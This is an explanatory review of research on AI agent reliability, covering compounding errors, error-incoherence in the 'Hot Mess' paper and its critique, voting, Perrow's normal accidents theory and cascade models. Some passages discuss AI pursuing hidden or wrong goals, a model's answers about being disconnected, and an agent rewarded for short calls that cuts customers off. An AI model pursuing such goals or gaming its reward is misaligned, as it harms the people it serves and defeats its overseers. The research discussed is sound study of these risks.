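The paper's results show that agents do worse on longer tasks. It also argues that performance falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failing, but the results don't show that this is generally true. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones and failures are independent, it should have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones. It succeeded on 22.2%, which the paper treats as evidence that one error makes the next more likely. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 84.8%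 when the prediction was 74%.

Khanal and colleagues also report that the best models' results varied more than twice as much on long tasks as on short ones, while the weakest models' results varied less. They present this as a sign of capability, but most of the pattern follows from the average success rates, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls towards zero at either extreme. Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 72.7% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 48.8% on the two longer ones. The formula gives a variance 1.26 times as high on the longer tasks, exactly the ratio the paper reports. Variance likewise rises when a strong model's success rate drops from 93% to 83%, which is closer to 50%, and falls when a weak model's rate drops from 18% to 5%.

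The researchers tried giving the agents a scratchpad to note what they had found, but on long tasks it made no difference or made the results worse for all ten models. They suspect that writing and rereading the notes used up steps the agents needed for the task. The test also stopped any attempt that used more than 120,000 tokens of input, so some failures on long tasks may be due more to this limit than to the model. The ten models didn't include any of the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which may handle long tasks better.

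### When one false claim leads to another

Zhou and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language models were becoming less reliable as they grew larger and were trained to follow instructions better. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looks for this problem within a single answer. A longer answer gives a model more opportunities to build on its own mistakes.

He had models of different sizes write long factual answers, then used Claude with web search to check each claim. He compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio of the first rate to the second rose steadily with model size, as shown by these figures for the smallest model and the 8-billion-parameter model.

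| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | about 80% | 1.08 |
| 8 billion parameters | 29% | about 50% | 1.71 |

The second and third columns both fall, but the ratio rises because the third falls more slowly. The larger model is less likely to add an unsupported claim even just after it has made one. Similarly, on one set of questions the smallest model's error rate rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, while the rate for a model with 32 billion parameters rose from 11% to about 28%. The larger model's error rate rose more, but even at the end of an answer it was less than half the smallest model's rate at the start. On these figures, the paper's title overstates the result, because overall accuracy mostly improved with size.

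Errors could also cluster because some topics are obscure, not because one error causes the next. Chakrabarti limited this problem by looking at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. Obscurity could still explain some of the clustering, since a person's career may be well documented and their childhood poorly documented. Errors in a biography would then cluster in the paragraphs on childhood.

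His experiment is better evidence of cause. Where a model's choice of words differed sharply from a stronger model's, he altered that choice to reduce the most erratic differences while keeping the average difference the same. With the best setting for each model, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The method needs the stronger model running throughout, so it is more a test of the explanation than a practical fix.

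The study has a single author, and no person checked Claude's verdicts on the claims. It covers English answers that open models wrote from memory, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. An agent that can search the web or run its code may find a mistake before building on it, so the effect size could be very different for agents.

Semantic entropy, a common way to find likely errors, has a model answer repeatedly and flags claims whose meaning changes between answers. In the four smaller Qwen3 models, its signal was about 30% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series, even though the later ones were almost four times as common. Once a model has written a false statement, it tends to continue from it with the same apparent certainty each time. A reader who finds one false claim in a long answer therefore has good reason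 to check the sentences after it, even if the detector flagged none of them.

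## Whether errors on harder tasks are more erratic

Asking a model the same question several times exposes a mistake only if the model doesn't repeat it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. This share rose as models spent longer reasoning or acting. If that holds generally, more of the failures on long, hard tasks will be ones nobody could have listed in advance.

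The researchers were instead asking whether very capable AI would pursue a wrong goal consistently, as many people who worry about it assume. One of them, Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that smarter AI might be as inconsistent as people, who undermine their own plans and change their objectives.

### Bias and variance

Suppose one bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, and another reads two kilograms too high half the time and two kilograms too low the other half. Both are wrong by two kilograms every time, but averaging many readings reduces the error only on the second.

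Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with the formula

total error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

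The first scale's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1. Because the measure is a share, it can rise while a model improves, as in this example.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The newer model has both lower bias and lower variance. Its error-incoherence is twice as high only because squared bias fell more (73%) than variance did (20%).

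The measure is easiest to interpret for a test that code either passes or fails. If a model's code passes in a share p of attempts, the total error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a test the model failed would pass on another attempt.

A model that passes a test 99 times in 100 therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99 on that test, although its results rarely change. It would score 0.96 out of 1 on the measure of run-to-run consistency that Rabanser and colleagues applied to agents. High error-incoherence means that a model's failures are erratic, but its results overall can still be consistent.

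### Longer reasoning and more erratic errors

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. These models made at least 30 attempts at each question. For the last test in the table, the researchers trained their own small models.

| Test | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer difficult science questions | The correct option |
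| MMLU | Answer general knowledge questions | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fix problems in real software | Passing all the automatic tests |
| Safety questions | Say, for example, how it would respond to being disconnected | The option labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Move step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function | The lowest point |

On GPQA and MMLU, the example questions in the prompt also varied between attempts, so some of the variance comes from the prompt. The commercial models could indicate uncertainty by giving a probability for each option instead of choosing one. The team measured the error in these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and got similar results with squared error.

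Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer on average. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. The pattern appeared in every kind of test, but the evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker because the paper leaves out question sets that showed no noticeable trend. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

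Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. But harder tasks don't necessarily make errors more erratic. If a task is far beyond a model, every attempt fails and error-incoherence is zero. On SWE-bench, the rise in error-incoherence means that another attempt would have avoided a larger share of the failures on longer tasks.

To control for difficulty, the team split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

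A critic on LessWrong offered another explanation for that result. A short argument may be able to make only one or two answers to a question plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

The paper's own results also suggest that long reasoning accompanies erratic errors more than it causes them. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which makes them reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors more erratic, error-incoherence should have risen.

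Unusually long reasoning can serve as a warning even if its cause is unknown. When a model reasons for far longer than usual about a familiar kind of question, it may be unsure of the answer, and its user could ask again. But length doesn't identify every kind of failure. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) studied whether a model's uncertainty over each word predicts a wrong answer. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, uncertainty in the early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than uncertainty across the whole, possibly because the model made a mistake near the start and stuck to it. In the other nine, the prediction kept improving to the end of the reasoning. Reasoning length did not differ systematically between the two groups. The early advantage was within the margin of error in most of the 14, so it only tentatively supports stopping a model early.

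### Do larger models make more erratic errors?

For language models, the effect of size on error-incoherence depends on how hard the question is. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then tested smaller Qwen3 models on each group. Larger models had lower total error in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Squared bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, while variance shrank more slowly on hard questions. Larger Gemma 3 models were also slightly more error-incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions, but larger Llama 3 models were not.

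The synthetic optimiser experiment gave a clearer result. Models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters were trained to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a function. Larger models got closer to that point, and their squared bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

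However, these models always took the same path from the same starting point, so their variance came from differences between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. This isn't quite what the other tests measured. The models were also thousands of times smaller than Qwen3 32B.

The third piece of evidence is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's earlier work. Five people ranked a mix of 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. These rankings are the opinions of 11 people, and the survey didn't measure the entities' errors.

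*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, accuses the researchers of emphasising their results selectively. The original abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that error-incoherence clearly rose with size in two of the three settings, the survey and the synthetic optimiser.

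The critique is right about the balance of evidence, because those two settings are the least like a language model in use. The results support the narrow claim that making a model larger does not reliably make its remaining errors on hard questions more consistent, but not the general claim that larger models fail more erratically. The team's revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

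### What "incoherent" means

The critique's main objection is to the word "coherent". In ordinary speech, a coherent agent has aims that fit together and acts on them. By the researchers' measure, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The critique also gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9% of its error is variance, but the error is so small that the model would be extremely competent, and we can't conclude from variance's share of the error that its aims are harmless.

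One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researcher distinguished this from making few errors and from making related errors within one attempt. The second distinction matters because an agent could commit to one wrong plan on its first attempt and a different wrong plan on its second. Its errors would be related within each attempt but still count as incoherent.

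The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised versions mostly replace "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", and the blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". In a new paragraph on limitations in the post, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that because bias is the distance from a known target, the method limits what they can say about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

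The revised abstract still predicts that AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The experiments are weak evidence for the second prediction. A model with a hidden aim might have no reason to answer a science question wrongly, so its errors on GPQA would reveal little about that aim. According to the paper, consistent errors should also dominate if developers train a model toward the wrong target. For example, a company that rewards an AI customer service agent for ending calls quickly may get one that cuts customers off every time.

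### When more attempts help

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged.

In the earlier example, averaging four answers would reduce the newer model's variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and its total error from 0.08 to 0.05, a fall of 38%. The older model's total error would fall by only 19%, from 0.20 to about 0.16. As more answers are averaged, the reductions would approach 50% and 25%, which are the two models' error-incoherence values. A model's error-incoherence is therefore the maximum share of its error that averaging can remove, so a high value is partly good news.

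Users often take the most common answer instead of averaging probabilities, and this can make a model worse. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, explain when. Let p be the chance that a model answers a question correctly, and κ the share of its wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong one. The right answer's expected lead in a vote is

p − κ(1 − p)

More votes make the right answer more likely to win if the lead is positive, and the most popular mistake more likely to win if it is negative. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, κ is 1/3 and the lead is 0.2, so voting helps. If all its mistakes fall on one option, κ is 1 and the lead is −0.2, and a majority vote of 21 attempts would be right only 17% of the time.

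Shen and Yao looked at questions on which a vote of 20 attempts gave the wrong answer. The wrong attempts often agreed with one another, and on many questions all of them chose the same option. This agreement was greater in larger models and in those designed for reasoning. Scattered mistakes seldom win a vote, so questions selected because voting had failed were bound to contain many shared mistakes. The result shows that voting leaves consistent errors behind. It does not show that most errors are consistent, so it is compatible with the finding that errors become more erratic as reasoning gets longer.

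Reasoning for longer didn't remove all of these errors either. Shen and Yao asked the model Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer, then had it solve the same problem with full reasoning. When its first answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer again 62% of the time on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The model was also poor at judging between its earlier and final answers. When an answer from partway through its reasoning differed from its final one, it chose the final one more than 95% of the time. On MuSR, it never chose the earlier answer when only that answer was right.

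Asking other models worked better. When a model's intermediate and final answers disagree, Shen and Yao's method gives the question to three different models without showing them those answers. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 59% to 66%. Some of that gain may simply come from using more capable models, since one of the three has 70 billion parameters. The method also depends on the other models not making the same mistake.

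### Planning for each kind of error

A firm that uses AI to read 10,000 invoices a month might face either kind of error. If the AI misreads 1% of them at random, the firm can't know which ones, but it can expect about 100 mistakes a month, usually between 80 and 120. If the AI reads every invoice twice and a person checks any disagreement, staff will check about 200 invoices, and only about one mistake will go undetected.

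Now suppose the AI misreads every invoice from one supplier, which sends 1% of the total. Having the AI read them twice doesn't reveal the mistakes, because both readings agree. If the supplier starts sending twice as many invoices, the number of mistakes doubles. Every other firm that uses the same AI for that supplier's invoices has the same problem. Once someone notices the pattern, though, staff can read those invoices themselves.

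Testing before use also works differently for the two kinds of error. One invoice from the troublesome supplier is enough to expose the consistent error, if the tester thinks to include it. A random error that occurs 1% of the time can easily go unnoticed even in 100 tests. If it does appear, an engineer who runs the same invoice again will probably see a correct reading and have nothing to investigate.

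Averaging several attempts can reduce erratic errors, but Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical when an agent cannot reset the world and try again. A firm could still have the agent prepare a payment several times and send it only if the versions agree. That is easy for one payment but much harder for a project of several hundred steps, because each attempt may take a different route and two good results may have little in common. The experiments also found the most erratic errors in those long projects.

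## How connection turns small faults into large failures

A misread invoice usually costs a firm one wrong payment, but it can cost far more if other software acts on the mistake. Suppose an AI reads €10,000 as €1,000,000, a payment program sends the money within seconds, and a treasury program takes out a loan to cover the shortfall. A clerk could have misread the invoice the same way. The loss is larger because the AI is connected to other programs that act quickly on its output.

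Charles Perrow, whose theory Venkatesan draws on, gave the classic account of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

### Perrow's two axes

Equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes, so designers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. But two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody anticipated and get past all the safeguards, as Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on his theory. Whether this leads to a serious accident depends on two properties of the system.

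In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways the operators did not plan and cannot readily see, so the operators don't understand what is going wrong. If the system is also tightly coupled, one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can work out the problem and intervene. Perrow calls an accident in such a system "normal" because the design makes it unavoidable in the long run, even if it is very rare.

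| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When a dam breaks, the failure is easy to understand, but nobody can stop the water. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. In a nuclear plant, failures are both hard to understand and hard to stop.

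Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Book Review*, a summary of *Normal Accidents* for a university course, describes four failures:

1. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps. These pumps moved water through the secondary cooling system, which carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water.
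2. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in front of them closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this.
3. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. In fact, it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

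All this took 13 seconds. The instruments then suggested that the reactor's cooling system was about to fill completely, which can burst pipes, so the operators followed their training and reduced the flow of emergency water. That made things worse, because the system was losing water through a valve they believed was shut. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and over half of the core melted. According to Perrow, three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one on its own.

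### An AI agent on the same axes

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers, where it reads alerts, changes settings and restarts programs. This is a complex system by Perrow's criteria. The agent knows the state of the servers only through logs and alerts, just as the operators at Three Mile Island knew the state of the valve only through a light. One account may give it access to otherwise unrelated programs. Its changes also alter the readings it acts on next, which creates a feedback loop. If those changes take effect immediately and nobody has to approve them, the system is also tightly coupled.

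The same model would be elsewhere on the chart if it could only propose changes for an engineer to install the next morning. The system would be just as complex, but people would have a night to notice a mistake. An agent's position therefore depends heavily on its permissions, which can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's switch to "auto mode" in Claude Code, for example, made many users' systems more tightly coupled in a single day. An AI replaced human approval, so the added risk depends on how many mistakes that AI catches.

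### Can anyone refute the theory?

Perrow's chart does not match industries' safety records very well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he put both nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous quadrant. Yet in more than 60 years no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining, which Perrow considered fairly linear and loosely coupled, has always been dangerous.

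Perrow's theory covers only system accidents, which come from unforeseen combinations of failures. Accidents caused by a preventable component failure are far more common, and he puts most mining accidents in that group.

But this defence makes the theory hard to refute. Perrow decided that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Decades without an accident don't count against the theory either, because normal accidents can be rare. A fair test would measure complexity and coupling first and count system accidents afterwards. Perrow acknowledged in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly by its accidents. He later cited a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in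 chemical plants and supported his theory, so a test is at least possible.

Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying individual designs instead of industries. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. Perrow himself says that separation rules loosened the coupling. On this view, accidents are normal only for a particular design, and engineers can usually choose another one if they accept some loss of efficiency. A company that connects an AI agent to its servers can make the same choice.

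They also object that an accident doesn't require anything to fail. When the *Mars Polar Lander* extended its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief signal, as the engineers expected. The onboard software followed its specification, treating the signal as a landing and shutting down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs, software and engines had all worked correctly.

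*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this argument to AI and objects that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safer with making it work better. An agent could pass every reliability test that Rabanser and colleagues devised and still contribute to an accident like the lander's, because testing the agent alone would not reveal that another program misinterprets its correct output.

### Organisations that rarely fail

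Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts challenged the idea that such accidents were inevitable by studying organisations that seemed to avoid them. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The researchers were also studying air traffic control and the management of a Californian electricity grid. All three did complex, dangerous work every day with very few serious errors.

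*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the habits that researchers thought these organisations shared. Their leaders put safety first, staff learn from near-misses, several people check critical steps, and those closest to a problem have the authority to act. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

It is hard to know whether these habits explain the good records, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Leveson and colleagues add that those organisations had unusual advantages, since their staff knew almost everything technical about their work and the technology changed slowly. Air traffic control, for example, had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. Companies that use AI agents have neither advantage. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, staff may barely have learned how one model fails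 before the next one arrives.

Letting anyone stop the work helps only when stopping is safe. A plane that abandons a landing on an aircraft carrier usually climbs into empty sky. At a busy airport, pilots who did the same have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Halting an AI agent while it is moving customer records between databases may leave both incomplete. The agent's designers therefore need to decide in advance where it can safely stop.

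The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. According to Robertson's review, his main cases include the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. Sagan used later events, such as the 1973 nuclear alert, to judge whether the military had learned from earlier errors. This was a demanding test of Perrow's pessimism, because few organisations have a stronger reason to avoid accidents.

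Sagan found many near-accidents that outsiders had not known about and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. He gives three reasons in the abstract of a related conference paper, *Limits of safety*. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several of them to fail together. Tight coupling makes other systems fail soon after the first. The people involved have their own interests, which limit what the organisation learns.

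The *Challenger* disaster illustrates the problem with extra safety devices. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, and managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed. But when the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too. Leveson and colleagues conclude that backups work well against random faults in loosely coupled systems but not against design errors.

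Sagan's evidence does not settle the argument, because no weapon detonated accidentally. As Leveson and colleagues observe, the near-accidents could mean that the military was lucky or that its defences worked well. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how likely each incident was to spread further, and a simple model shows why experience is a poor guide to that likelihood.

### A simple model of a cascade

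Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average. One fault then causes R failures, those cause R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original fault, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5, one fault leads to two failures on average. At R = 0.9, it leads to ten.

The spread around that average depends on how the number of further failures varies. A common assumption is that it follows a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when there are many independent opportunities and each is unlikely. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, here R. Let m be the average total and V its variance. Every failure that the first fault causes starts a smaller cascade of its own, with the same m and V. The variance of a sum of a random number of cascades is the average number times V, plus the variance of the number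 times m², so

V = RV + Rm²

Since m = 1/(1 − R), this gives V = R/(1 − R)³. The standard deviation is the square root of V.

| R | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance that the fault causes nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

As R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average cascade size grows fivefold and its standard deviation grows fifteenfold. The size of the next cascade therefore becomes much harder to predict as R approaches 1, even for someone who knows R exactly.

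People rarely know R exactly, and an error in estimating it also changes the expected number of failures more when R is near 1. An engineer who estimates R at 0.5, give or take 0.05, should expect an average of 1.8 to 2.2 failures. With the same margin around 0.9, the range is 6.7 to 20.

The average is also a poor guide to a typical incident. At R = 0.9, more than half of all faults cause at most one further failure. Only about 1.7% lead to more than 100 failures, but those cascades account for about a third of all failures. An operator who has dealt with 40 incidents has an even chance of never having seen a cascade that large.

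Disasters in the chemical industry seem to be rare for a somewhat similar reason. After the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential for catastrophe. Perrow explains that a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a population nearby and no warning, and those conditions had not occurred together.

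A long series of harmless incidents can lead an organisation to think its practices are safer than they are. A study of the *Challenger* disaster used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a breach of safety rules after it has repeatedly done no harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that this is now happening in AI development. The cascade model shows how easily it could happen. Suppose a company stops requiring approval for an agent's actions and R rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The share of faults that cause no further faults falls only from 45% to 41%, so staff would notice little difference, although the average total number of faults in a cascade has doubled.

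If R is 1 or more, the formula for the average no longer applies, and a cascade can continue until it runs out of systems or someone stops it. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) proves a similar result for a broad class of very large networks, using a quantity that plays the role of R. When that quantity is below 1, a single failure affects a negligible share of the network, but when it is above 1, the failure has some chance of bringing down a substantial share. Even at R = 1.1, about 82% of faults die out by themselves, so seeing a few die out is weak evidence that R is below 1.

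In the model, R stays the same throughout a cascade. In practice, it may fall as people notice the problem and disconnect their systems. It may also rise, for example when the remaining servers take over the work of those that failed.

### When more connections make a system safer

More connections raise R if a service needs all of its suppliers. Suppose each supplier is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. A service that needs four of them is down 3.9% of the time, and one that needs ten is down 9.6% of the time. More connections can lower R if suppliers can replace one another.

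*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) analyses networks in which each member fails once a certain share of its neighbours has failed. With a threshold of 20%, a member fails if one of its four neighbours has failed (25%), but not if one of ten has (10%). According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), if all members have the same threshold φ and k neighbours on average, a single failure can set off a very large cascade only when φ is less than 1/k. Extra connections therefore help to stop this kind of cascade, although they help a disease to spread, since a person can catch it from one infected contact.

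Very sparse networks are also safe in Watts's model. Whitney notes in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that when members average fewer than about one connection each, the network breaks into separate pieces and a failure cannot travel far. Large failures can occur between these extremes, and over a wider range of connectivity when some members have lower thresholds than others. A few fragile services can therefore make a network less stable than its average member would suggest.

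The size of the original loss also matters. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi modelled banks that lend to one another and may default when a borrower cannot repay. Dense connections made the system more stable after small losses, because many banks shared the losses. When losses exceeded a certain size, the same connections spread the damage, and banks did better in groups that had few links to other groups.

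A simplified example shows both effects. Each of ten firms can absorb a loss of up to €10 million and passes any excess to the firms it is connected to. The table shows how many other firms fail when one collapses.

| Loss the first firm passes on | All connected to all | Connected in a ring | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| €45 million | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| €180 million | 9 | 9 | 4 |

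When every firm is connected to every other, the smaller loss costs each of the nine remaining firms €5 million, which they can all afford. The larger loss costs each of them €20 million, and they all fail. If the firms are divided into two groups, four of the nine fail and five survive, whichever loss occurs. Years of small losses would therefore make the fully connected system look like the best of the three.

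Networks can also depend on each other. A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. After a 2003 blackout in Italy, physicists modeled this dependence, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). Their paper, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), paired each member of one network with a member of the other, so that neither could work alone. Members also stopped working if they lost their connection to the main part of their own network. A failure could then go back and forth between the two networks, disconnecting more members each time.

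A single random network with an average of four connections per member keeps a connected core until about 75% of its members have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse suddenly when about 39% of the members of one have failed. Just before that point, 31% of members still work, and just after it, almost none do, so an operator who watched only the number of working members would get little warning.

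The same thing could happen if a cloud company used an AI agent to repair its servers and ran the agent on those servers. A fault in the servers would disable the agent meant to repair them. The model exaggerates this danger for most real systems, because its members have no backups and are paired at random. The cloud company, for example, could run a copy of its repair agent somewhere else.

Perrow moderated his view of the wider world after 1 January 2000. Many people had feared that software unable to handle the new date would cause failures everywhere. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated. He gave much of the credit to repairs organisations had made beforehand, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He suggested that his theory best fits single systems, such as a chemical plant, and that dense, overlapping connections may offer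 unplanned ways around a failure.

### What raises or lowers R when AI is involved

R is roughly the number of systems that act on another system's output, multiplied by the chance that a failure in that system makes each of them fail before anyone stops it. Suppose eight programs rely on an agent's price list, and each has a 10% chance of failing when the list is wrong. R is then 0.8. If programs further down the chain have as many dependents and the same chance of failing, one wrong list leads to an average of five failures, counting the list itself. If removing a check raises the chance to 12%, R becomes 0.96 and the average rises to 25.

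Faster spread raises that chance. Suppose a fault takes an hour to reach each of two other programs, and staff need 30 minutes on average to find and isolate it. If their response time follows an exponential distribution, they are too late e^(−60/30), or 14%, of the time, and R, the average number of programs the fault spreads to, is 0.27. If AI agents pass the fault on after one minute, staff are too late 97% of the time and R is 1.93. But if AI monitoring also cuts the average response time to 30 seconds, R returns to 0.27, because it depends here only on the ratio of the two times. AI therefore makes cascades more likely only if it speeds up the spread of faults more than it speeds up the response.

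Automatic action also raises R, because nobody questions a bad result before another system uses it. The risk is especially great when agents take instructions from one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that closely linked agents may amplify errors because they keep trusting an agent even when its actions do harm. This is a cascade, unlike several agents independently making the same mistake.

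People can also help a small fault spread. *The Missing Variable* (2025) describes how a very reliable AI system and poorly trained operators can together produce a culture of complacency that neither would produce alone. If an AI tool is right 99 times in a row, the operator may have stopped checking it by the hundredth. Better accuracy then makes failures less frequent but makes each one more likely to spread.

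Hidden dependencies make R larger than it appears. A company that counts three programs using its agent's output may not know about a fourth that a supplier added in an update. Dependencies are hard to count because they arise at several levels. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the risks from a single model, several models together, a model built into an online platform, and a model built into an institution. Testing the model covers only the first of these risks.

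Isolation reduces the number of systems a failure can reach. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), AI in closed settings, or with few outside connections, is likely to pose less severe risks. In the Hindustan Times, Venkatesan recommends keeping fridges and water pumps off the internet if they don't need it, or at least making sure they can work without it. Isolation also has a drawback, as the two groups of five firms showed. A hospital whose computers aren't connected to another hospital's is protected from faults there, but it can't send its work there when its own computers fail.

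A delay gives people time to catch a mistake before it spreads. It does little harm when a bank transfer can wait until the afternoon, but it can be harmful in an emergency. A company that holds every software update for a week is better protected against faulty updates, but criminals have an extra week to exploit any weakness the update would have fixed. A sensible rule would delay actions that are hard to undo and let the agent do the rest at once.

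A fallback keeps a dependent service running after the system it relies on has failed. Venkatesan argues that every important service should be able to continue without its computers, even if badly, and that staff should practise for this. He would also require someone to confirm, before a company switches on an agent, that it stops and hands over to a person when something goes wrong. A fallback must differ from the system it replaces. If an agent fails because its model misreads a certain kind of request, a second agent that uses the same model will probably misread it too.

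## Why shared models fail together

Systems that share a model can fail together even if they never exchange data. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same model to read chest scans, and a manufacturer changes how its scanners store images. The model may misread the new files in all hundred hospitals on the same morning. Disconnecting the hospitals from one another would stop a cascade but not this failure, because no fault travels between them.

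### The arithmetic of correlation

Suppose each of n systems fails on a given day with probability p. The expected number of failures is np, however closely the failures are linked. The spread around that average depends on the correlation ρ between any two systems, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is its square root. For 100 systems that each fail on 1% of days, it rises quickly with the correlation.

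| Correlation | Expected failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 |

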